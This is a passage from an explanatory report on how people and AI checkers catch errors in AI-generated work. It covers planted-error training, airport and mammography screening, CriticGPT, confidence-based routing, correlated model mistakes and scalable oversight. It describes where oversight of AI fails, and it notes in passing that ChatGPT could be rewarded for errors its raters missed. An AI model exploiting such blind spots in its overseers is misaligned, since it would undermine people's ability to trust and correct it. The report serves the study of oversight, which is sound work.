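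How much this kind of learning helps a checking team depends on how the team uses confidence ratings. Suppose a manager sends an item to a second checker whenever the first is less than 90% sure. If the first checker becomes more cautious, more items will get a second check, including some that would otherwise have gone unchallenged. If the manager instead sends the 10% of items the first checker is least sure about, lowering all the ratings by the same rule will not change which items are sent.

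The test came in the same session as the practice and used the same kind of image, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other tasks. Participants also judged the cells themselves, not the AI's work. A cautious display helps overconfident people but could make an already cautious person perform worse. The paper also says that anyone who alters an AI's probabilities for teaching should disclose it and keep the accurate ones available.

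### Professional courses

Some courses teach checking without planting errors. Shakiba and Chaffey studied the AI journals that students kept in one such course at the University of Sydney. For each exchange with an AI tool, students recorded the prompt, the output, why they used the tool and how they verified the output. They rated the output as perfect, slightly flawed or seriously wrong, and rated their confidence in that judgement from 1 to 5. If they found a flaw, they had to describe what they did about it.

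The journals cover 962 exchanges. When students reported intervening, they most often changed the output themselves (51% of the cases the researchers could classify) or revised the prompt (28%). Students had to complete the journals but received no marks for them, so they had less reason to invent impressive corrections.

The exercise requires students to make a judgement and explain it, but they aren't told whether they were right, so a student who wrongly rates an output as perfect may never find out. An instructor could address this by adding a few outputs with known errors and discussing them after students submit their ratings.

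A similar proposal in law comes from Lucie Allen, co-chief executive of the legal training company Barbri. In Runyon (2026), *The missing skill in legal AI training*, she recommends a checklist for AI-assisted work. The lawyer confirms that each source exists, checks its content, and makes sure they understand it well enough to explain or defend the point without AI. Junior lawyers and students also submit a "judgment memo" that explains where they used AI, what they questioned and how they identified errors.

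The checklist separates finding a citation from understanding it. A real case that doesn't support the argument would pass a search for invented citations, but a lawyer who has to explain the case is more likely to notice the problem. The memo also shows a supervisor how the junior lawyer checked the work, which a corrected document doesn't. Allen gives no evidence that either tool improves checking, and her company has a commercial interest in the subject because it plans to launch a simulation tool for legal training. A law firm could test the checklist by having lawyers check briefs with known errors, with and without it.

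### What would show that training works

To show transfer, a study has to find that people check new work better some time after training. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a way to test this for people who use AI to check claims they read online. It would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

- people who see the AI's verdict before giving their own
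- people who see the evidence and judge the claim before seeing the AI's verdict
- people who practise on similar claims without AI
- people who spend the same time on an unrelated activity

After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. The effect of one kind of practice relative to another is

transfer effect = average delayed score after one kind of practice − average delayed score after the other

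Suppose people who practised with AI later judge 70% of new claims correctly, while those who practised without it get 75% right and those who did the unrelated activity get 62% right. Practice with AI has a transfer effect of +8 percentage points compared with no extra practice and −5 points compared with practice without AI. The −5 means that people would have learned more by practising without AI, not that AI made them worse than before. Trattner also warns that failing to find a clear difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

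The control group is essential because people's performance can change for reasons other than practice. Trattner cites a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. They may have lost skill, but other changes over the same period could also explain the fall. A control group that spent equal hours on real work would also help measure σ, the value of simulated practice in the economic model.

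A delay between training and testing is needed because people may remember a technique or stay suspicious only briefly. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, which Trattner also describes, AI help improved people's accuracy while they had it, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from one session to the next.

The new work should also differ from the practice items by varying amounts. A student trained on loops that start one place too far could face other loop errors, then programs in another language, then a spreadsheet. A student who improves only on the loops has probably learned to recognise a particular bug, while one who also improves on the spreadsheet may have learned a more general habit, such as testing the limits of each requirement.

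Finally, the test should include natural errors, as well as correct work so that researchers can measure false alarms. In the Auckland data, natural bugs needed larger edits than seeded ones, and students who responded to a natural bug with a new prompt often had to clarify what the program was supposed to do. Someone who had practised only on small seeded bugs might become good at patching code and still overlook a program that solves the wrong problem.

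Such a study would have to be larger than the HypoCompass trial. Suppose training raises the catch rate from 50% to 60%, and each person checks 20 wrong items. If every verdict were independent, about 20 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But some people are better checkers than others, so one person's verdicts tend to be alike. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the study would need about 56 people per group. If a third of the participants didn't return for the delayed test, it would have to start with about 84 per group.

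## Keeping human checkers alert when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It matters more as AI systems improve, because a reviewer may then read hundreds of correct items for every wrong one.

In one experiment in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for targets in cluttered images. They missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of the images, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%.

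Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe estimates that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. He adds that people can't overcome the effect by reminding themselves that the search is important.

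Errors can also be common overall while each kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports an experiment in which people missed more of whichever target was rarer, even though the overall rate of targets stayed the same. So a reviewer who reliably notices wrong dates may still overlook an unusual kind of mistake.

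### Why people miss more

When errors are rare, people could become less able to tell them from correct work, or they could become more lenient. Leniency can be sensible in this case because it avoids many false alarms, but not when a single miss would be very harmful, as with a bomb in a suitcase.

Most of the evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because they become more lenient. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half of the images had a target with searches in which few did, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, fell by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. Professionals and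 novices did not reliably differ. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback had this effect because nearly all of it confirmed that there was nothing to find, which strengthened people's expectation of finding nothing. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect when people sort items into categories, and they start to include borderline cases in the rare category. For example, an editor who rarely sees a serious error might begin to flag matters of taste. Telling reviewers whether each verdict was right could therefore make them miss more errors, unless they also see errors fairly often.

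### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Many airports use threat image projection to make threats seem more common. The software adds a recorded X-ray of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether the bag is safe, the system records the decision and immediately reveals the fictional threat. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

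Screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of the fictional threats, but this doesn't show that the system helps them find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes such a direct benefit as a possibility, since airports have mainly used the system for training and monitoring. It is also hard to tell how well a screener's score predicts detection of real threats, because real threats are rare and an airport may never learn about the ones that get through. Covert tests with dummy weapons would be a better check.

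The scores are only useful if the fictional threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. After adjusting for the extra missed threats in the sample, the researchers found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. A screener who learns to spot such flaws can get a high score without getting better at finding weapons.

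Screeners also train on a computer, away from the queue. In adaptive training, the software chooses images from a library according to what the trainee has missed, so someone who overlooks knives seen from the end gets more of them. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies that found screeners need initial and recurrent computer training to reach and maintain high detection. These findings support regular practice, but they aren't evidence that adapting the images to the trainee helps. Researchers would have to compare adaptive training with the same number of hours on randomly chosen images to measure that benefit.

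This kind of practice teaches people what threats look like. It may do less to keep them from becoming lenient when threats are rare, which also happens to trained screeners.

### Laboratory tests of planted targets

Becker and colleagues list several simpler remedies for the prevalence effect that have failed: making people wait before answering, showing them half of the image at a time, and using eye tracking to point out areas they hadn't examined. Telling people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present, did remove the effect. But the effect returned when another team then asked people whether the item they had picked really was a target. Asking a reviewer to name the weakest step in a proof might run into the same problem once the reviewer has to decide whether that step is wrong.

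Planting extra targets has worked better. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which had a T. One version added 50 images, either mixed in with the rest and all containing a T, or inserted as a block in which half did. After each extra image, the students learned whether it had a T, and any T was circled in red. With the extra images, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with Ts and Os, planting targets raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

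The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. Students got no better at finding Os when every planted target was a T, or at finding Ts when every planted target was an O. Eye tracking showed that people examined about as many letters as before but looked first at those resembling the most frequently planted target. A final experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

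Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result from simulated mammograms. They compared two ways of using the same amount of readers' time:

- Two students examined each image and a third settled disagreements, as in the screening programme in Victoria, Australia.
- One student examined each image and spent the time saved on extra images with planted tumours, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. Other students reviewed the verdicts.

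When tumours were hard to tell from the background, planting probably raised the catch rate, but the false-alarm rate almost tripled to about 20% and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, planting had to make up for the loss of the second reader, so the experiment doesn't show how much planting would help someone who already works alone.

The two sets of results may differ because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. In the eye-tracking experiment, before any planting, more than half of the missed targets were ones that people never looked at directly. But a blurred tumour can be hard to judge even under close inspection, so a person who expects more tumours will also see more that aren't there. The distinction probably matters for AI-generated work too. A misquoted figure is obvious to anyone who compares it with the source, whereas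 a weak statistical argument may still be hard to judge after an hour of thought.

### Test sets in breast screening

Breast screening in the UK tests readers on separate sets of known cases instead of planting cancers in their daily work. The scheme, PERFORMS, dates from 1991 and is now compulsory. Readers receive 60 cases twice a year, including difficult cancers and normal mammograms, according to Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*

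*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes how screening centres contribute mammograms and experienced radiologists help the organisers choose the cases and mark each cancer using biopsy reports. Readers examine the images in their usual clinic, record what they find and where, and later receive their results.

Scores on these tests only weakly predict performance on real cases. Chen, James and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, compared the scores of 452 readers with their records in the English screening programme. Readers with unusually poor scores detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, while the others detected 7.9, a difference of three or four cancers per 5,000 women.

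In an earlier analysis of 533 readers, published in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, Chen, Dong and colleagues looked at the share of women recalled for further tests who turned out to have cancer. The correlation between test results and real screening was 0.141. The researchers call this strong, but if two readers are chosen at random, the one who does better on the test also does better in real screening only about 57% of the time. The scheme can help identify readers who may need support, but a single score is weak evidence about any one reader. Because the test contains many cancers, it also can't show how alert a reader is when cancers are rare.

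It is less clear whether taking the tests improves detection. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, studied 41 readers who used a similar Australian scheme. Their median detection rate rose from 55.2 cancers per 10,000 cases in the two years before their first test to 61.6 in the two years after the test year. This rise could be due to chance, and the comparison had no control group. However, earlier studies by the same team found that readers who took the tests improved more than their peers.

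New equipment can have an effect of similar size. Blanks, Given Wilson and colleagues (2018) found that switching from film to digital mammography in England raised detection by 14%.

Qenam and colleagues also compared the 28 readers whose detection rate rose with the 13 whose rate fell. On the test, the median reader in the first group caught 92.5% of cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 33.5%, compared with 85% and 17% in the second group. These medians imply a d′ of about 1.9 for the first group and 2.0 for the second, so the main difference was that the first group reported cancer more readily.

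In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. The recall rate fell among 317 readers who took the regular tests before and after it. The readers may have become better at recognising harmless features, but a lower recall rate could also mean they had become more lenient.

### Rowe's argument about checking reliable tools

Universities and employers often tell people to check everything an AI system produces. In *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, Rowe (2026) argues that this advice becomes self-defeating as the systems improve. Its unstated purpose is to make students sceptical of the tool by having them repeatedly find its mistakes. But a better tool makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are plausible and hard to catch. Students therefore check carefully, find nothing and conclude that the tool is reliable. Because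 checking takes effort and goes unrewarded, they gradually stop doing it, which psychologists call extinction.

An essay in Social Europe describes how newspaper editors check AI-written summaries. In 2023 the Norwegian newspaper VG published a summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, when he had actually posed for a photographer. The model had misread a word. At the newspapers where the essay's author works, an editor now reads every summary before publication. The author worries that an editor who finds no errors for a month will keep reading the summaries but stop paying attention.

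Rowe's argument is based on reasoning rather than data. Some of the growing trust is justified, because a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 answers deserves more trust than one that is wrong once in ten. The research on prevalence supports the prediction that people will miss more errors as errors become rare, but it doesn't test the whole argument. People in those experiments keep searching but become less willing to report a target, whereas Rowe expects people to lose the will to check. That loss would happen over months, so an hour-long laboratory experiment wouldn't detect it.

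Rowe recommends teaching students which claims they can check independently, and having them practise where checking gets results. That may suit a classroom, but an editor who has to approve every summary can't limit checking to the summaries where it gets results.

### Planting errors in live work

Planted errors could give such an editor some of the missing feedback. Suppose the editor reads 200 summaries a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious error. A natural error turns up about once a week, and an editor who misses it may never find out. If the newspaper plants four errors a day and reveals each one after the editor's verdict, the editor gets feedback four times a day. After 20 working days, the newspaper can also estimate the share of planted errors the editor catches. If the editor catches 60 of the 80, the true rate is probably between about 64% and 83%. The four or so natural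 errors in that period would be too few for a useful estimate.

However, four errors in 200 summaries might not make the editor much more alert. That is a rate of only 2%, whereas planting targets in the laboratory studies raised the share of images with a target to between about 17% and 44%. The newspaper would have to plant about 20 errors a day to reach even 10%.

Dong and colleagues planted errors in an AI judge's scores, and Pădurean and colleagues planted them in code for students, but nobody was going to publish or use the faulty work in either case. In live review, someone must remove each planted error before the work is released. This is easy with airport software, which alters only the image of the bag. A newspaper could plant errors in a copy and publish from the original, but it would then have to transfer the editor's other corrections to the original. With code, colleagues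 might start building on the altered version before anyone reveals the error.

A small failure rate in removing planted errors could cancel the benefit of planting them. Suppose planting helps the editor catch three of the month's four natural errors instead of two, so one fewer reaches readers. If the editor misses 20 of the 80 planted errors and the software fails to remove one of those 20, the newspaper publishes as many errors as before.

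The planted errors also need to resemble the ones the AI system makes. If the newspaper plants only wrong dates and misspelled names, the editor may get better at finding those but no better at noticing that a photographer's "shot" has become a shooting. In the letter experiments, people did not get clearly worse at finding unplanted targets, but they didn't improve either. Real errors from the past are good ones to plant, though they can't represent new kinds of mistake.

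When nearly all the work is correct, a higher false-alarm rate would lead to many more needless investigations. If the rate rose from 7% to 20%, roughly as it did in Chen and Howe's harder task, an editor reading 1,000 summaries would wrongly flag about 200 instead of 70, and someone would have to investigate the extra 130.

Planting errors also takes up attention because, once the software removes one, the editor has to reread the summary in case it also contains a natural error. That takes a minute for a summary but much longer for a proof. If a proof takes 90 minutes to check and 2% of proofs have a planted error, a reviewer gets feedback from planted errors only once every 75 hours of work on average. Daily feedback would require planting an error in about one in five proofs, so a separate test set may be more practical for long work.

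## Machine help for human checkers, and shared mistakes

Even an alert reviewer may lack the knowledge or time to find a fault. An AI system may be able to help by writing a critique that lists possible faults, looking up evidence, or offering its own verdict. A manager can also let the AI decide some cases alone and send the rest to people.

A machine's help can make people more accurate but still leave them less accurate than the machine alone. Suppose a person judges 75% of items correctly, a machine 88%, and the person with the machine's help 82%. The help adds seven percentage points to the person's accuracy, but the machine alone is still six points better. On accuracy grounds, the person's time is justified only if the two together are more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite a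 review which found that teams of people and AI systems often fall short of this.

### Written critiques of code

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. The company was training ChatGPT on ratings from paid contractors, so ChatGPT could be rewarded for errors the contractors missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained the critic and whether it helped contractors.

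Most of CriticGPT's training data came from a procedure called tampering. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as a code reviewer would. The contractor also tested the bug on an existing AI critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts, and then ranked several AI critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

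The planted bug gave contractors something definite to look for in a critique. When the code had no planted bug, they agreed less about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did much worse.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred AI critiques 63% of the time. These bugs were probably easier for people to catch, because a contractor had already caught each one once.

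CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

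Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and covers two passages, while another scores 0.7 and covers five. With a length bonus of 0.05 per passage, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the system picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so it picks the longer one.

To form teams, the researchers gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were more complete than the ones contractors wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial objections than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the contractors' own. The teams therefore pass the test only if it counts false objections as well as caught bugs, because CriticGPT alone could not match their combination of completeness and accuracy at any length setting.

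In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rated supposedly flawless answers again without a critique, they gave such low ratings 6% of the time. The critiques may have pointed out real faults, but they may also have persuaded some contractors of faults that weren't there.

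These results come from a 2024 model and short pieces of code, so they are a poor guide to how well current critics review a large project.

### Dividing the cases by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking, where the task was to decide whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Three trained raters labelled each of 1,918 sentences, and the majority label served as ground truth.

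The machine checker was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers discarded badly formatted runs, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the checker's confidence. They then applied a simple rule:

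- If confidence is above 0.62, accept the machine's verdict.
- If it is 0.62 or lower, use the majority verdict of several people.

If 30 of 33 usable runs label a sentence accurate, confidence is 0.91 and the machine's label is used. If only 20 do, confidence is 0.61 and people judge the sentence instead.

Across all the sentences, the machine was right 87.7% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The people were recruited online and not selected for skill at fact-checking. On the 280 sentences that the rule sent to them, they were right 71.3% of the time and the machine 60.5%. Using their verdicts on those sentences gave about 30 more correct verdicts and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. That passes the test by a small margin, but the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

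The rule can't catch errors that the machine makes confidently. The figures imply that the machine got about 236 sentences wrong, and that about 125 of these were among the 1,638 it decided alone, so no person would have seen them.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

The researchers next tested whether seeing some of the machine's output would help people do better on the difficult sentences. They used ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw either different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, or two opposing arguments in a simple form of debate. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

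| Help shown | When the machine's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. A caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the rest of that row.

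Evidence helped people when the machine was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the machine was right, but caused over-reliance, meaning that people did worse on the machine's mistakes than they would have alone. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without reasoning. A verdict alone seemed to do some harm too, but that difference could be due to chance. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, and neither did the opposing arguments. People may have ignored them.

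Evidence was the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. But even if none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ this much from no help. The finding about over-reliance is more certain because the drop was much larger. Offering people a bonus for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance.

Whether to show people the machine's verdict depends on how often the machine is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, showing the reasoning and verdicts would work better than showing evidence, but only if the machine was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the machine alone would do better than a person with either kind of help. People would probably do better on easier sentences, which would change these thresholds, but a verdict still seems to help most when a person can add least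 to the machine's accuracy.

The best result came from dividing the cases and giving people the evidence. Their majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. But some of these people had practised in earlier rounds, and the researchers compared them with people from the first round.

In a later round, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. They may have learned from practice, or less accurate people may have dropped out. Evidence no longer helped, and showing the machine's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. Dividing the cases still raised accuracy, to 90.3% even without assistance. The benefit of dividing the cases is therefore better established than that of showing evidence.

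### How to lay out a model's reasoning

A reviewer can also check a model's written reasoning step by step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format of that reasoning matters. They had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six, and planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for the errors.

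| Layout | Located the planted error | False alarms | Share of people who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Steps, with a score for agreement between several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

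The most popular layout, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors. A company that asks its reviewers which layout they prefer could therefore choose one that makes errors harder to locate.

Each person judged one solution in each layout in this part of the study, so every layout received at most 50 verdicts, divided between correct and faulty solutions. The gap between plain steps and the plan in locating errors is probably too large to be chance. The gap in false alarms could easily be chance, since 7.7% and 20.8% match 2 mistakes in 26 verdicts and 5 in 24. The researchers also planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the layouts, so the test was not the same for every layout. They did not measure how well a machine would have found the errors, so the results can't show whether any layout produces complementarity.

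### When maker and checker make the same mistakes

Any checker, assisted or not, is less useful if it tends to miss the particular errors that the maker makes. The share of all work that is wrong and gets through is

undetected errors = P(work is wrong) × P(checker misses it, given that it is wrong)

Suppose 10% of the items an AI system produces are wrong. If the checker misses 20% of the wrong items, 2% of all items are undetected errors. If shared mistakes raise the miss rate to 60%, undetected errors rise to 6% of all items.

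A test on planted errors could hide the problem, because the checker might miss only 20% of those but 60% of the maker's own errors. More errors can also go undetected with a better maker. If it is wrong only 5% of the time but the checker misses 60% of its errors, 3% of all items are undetected errors, compared with the original 2%.

Catalini and colleagues include a penalty for such correlated errors in their economic model, but they assume its size. To measure how alike two models' mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared their answers to multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers' measure, CAPA, counts only agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

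CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and chose at random among the wrong options, they would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

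The full CAPA measure also uses the probabilities each model gives to the options. If one model gives two answers 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, CAPA counts the models as agreeing about half the time, although their top choices differ.

### Judges favour similar models

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. The pattern also held across model families, so choosing a judge from another developer may not remove the bias.

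The researchers then compared 130 models, grouping them by accuracy and measuring how similar each was to models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this continues, errors will become harder for people to find while AI checkers become more likely to share them. These findings are correlations from multiple-choice tests, which may not represent proofs or reports.

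*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns across more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Shared mistakes affect a checker that solves the problem itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. Suppose it fails half of the questions that the maker fails. If it gives the same wrong answer as the maker on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the maker's errors. If it chose among the wrong answers at random, it would miss about 17%.

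### Shared flaws or just hard questions

Two models may also fail together because some questions are hard for any model. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data both earlier studies used, allowing each question to have its own difficulty. Most of the apparent similarity between models shrank, and some became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

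The new analysis is inconclusive because the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own results. If every model shares a weakness, the questions it affects simply look hard. OpenAI's models seemed almost independent when analysed alone, but looked more alike once models from other companies were added. In a larger and more varied collection, models still formed groups that seemed to reflect who had built them and how. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity in that collection is real.

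Difficulty alone can increase undetected errors, so a company that relies on a checker has a problem whether the maker and checker share a blind spot or simply struggle with the same hard tasks. Suppose half of a maker's tasks are easy and half are hard. It gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong, or 10% overall. The checker misses 5% of errors on easy tasks and 35% on hard ones, which averages 20%. Undetected errors then affect 3.2% of all the work, more than the 2% found by multiplying the two averages, because most errors are on hard tasks, where the checker misses more of them. The remedy depends on the cause. A more capable checker or more time may help with hard tasks, while a shared blind spot calls for a different kind of checker.

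### Whether other models, tools or people add independence

Using several AI judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another, and scored them against the majority verdict of 100 people. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is approximately

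effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, it is about 2.2. If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual figure was 72.0%, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. On two related tests, the best judge beat the panel. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

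Models share mistakes to varying degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges supplied as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Two copies of the same model that differed only in their random training seed made more similar errors than different models did on average. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models therefore seem to add some independence, but adding more of them soon helps little.

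Some reported correlations can overstate how much models share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

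Tools can add information that a model lacks. A test suite runs the code, and a web search may find a source that contradicts the model's claim. But a model still chooses the search terms and may write the tests. In VerifierBench, some agents wrote tests that repeated their own mistaken assumptions. A tool provides a more independent check when its rules or expected results come from a source other than the model.

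People provide some independence too. In the fact-checking study, they were more accurate than the machine on the sentences where it was least confident. Kohli puts the human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges and the AI panel at 2.2 to 2.5. But the ground truth was the majority human verdict, so any mistake that most people shared counted as correct.

Showing people a machine's verdict can take away much of this independence. On the difficult sentences that the machine got wrong, people were wrong 38.5% of the time when working alone and about 55% of the time when they saw the machine's reasoning and verdicts. Jain and colleagues cite research which found that having people decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. A company that does this also gets two separate verdicts to compare and a record of how often people and the machine make the same mistake.

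## How trained checking relates to scalable oversight

Training helps a checker judge harder work, while a scalable oversight method changes the question so that a weaker checker can answer it. For example, a newcomer to mathematics can't tell whether a 200-step proof is correct. Years of training might change that. Alternatively, if one AI system claims that step 84 is wrong and another defends it, the newcomer only has to decide whether step 84 follows from the steps before it.

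Answering the smaller question still takes some skill. If step 84 uses a theorem the newcomer has never heard of, narrowing the dispute to that step may not help. Training is also limited, because nobody can teach people to judge work that no person understands.

### Scoring non-experts against experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to test oversight methods. The name refers to the AI system's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts use an oversight method to judge the system's work or get good answers from it, and researchers compare the results with the experts' answers. Bowman and colleagues ran sandwiching experiments on question answering in 2022. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes both as studies of whether a model's help can bring weaker supervisors close to expert judgement.

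One way to score a method is by how much of the gap it closes:

share of the gap closed = (non-experts with the method − non-experts alone) / (experts − non-experts alone)

If non-experts are right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the method, and experts are right 90% of the time, the method closes 40% of the gap.

Sandwiching uses experts' answers as labels, so it needs the same kind of ground truth as a verification benchmark. It also has the same weakness, because a method can score well by repeating the experts' mistakes.

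The design could also show how training and an oversight method work together. Researchers would need four groups of non-experts: one with training, one with the method, one with both and one with neither. Suppose training alone raises accuracy from 55% to 63% and the method alone raises it to 69%. If both together reach 82%, training makes the method more useful. If they reach only 70%, training adds little once the method is in place.

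### How a debate works

A typical debate between two AI systems has four steps:

1. Each debater receives one of two opposing answers to defend.
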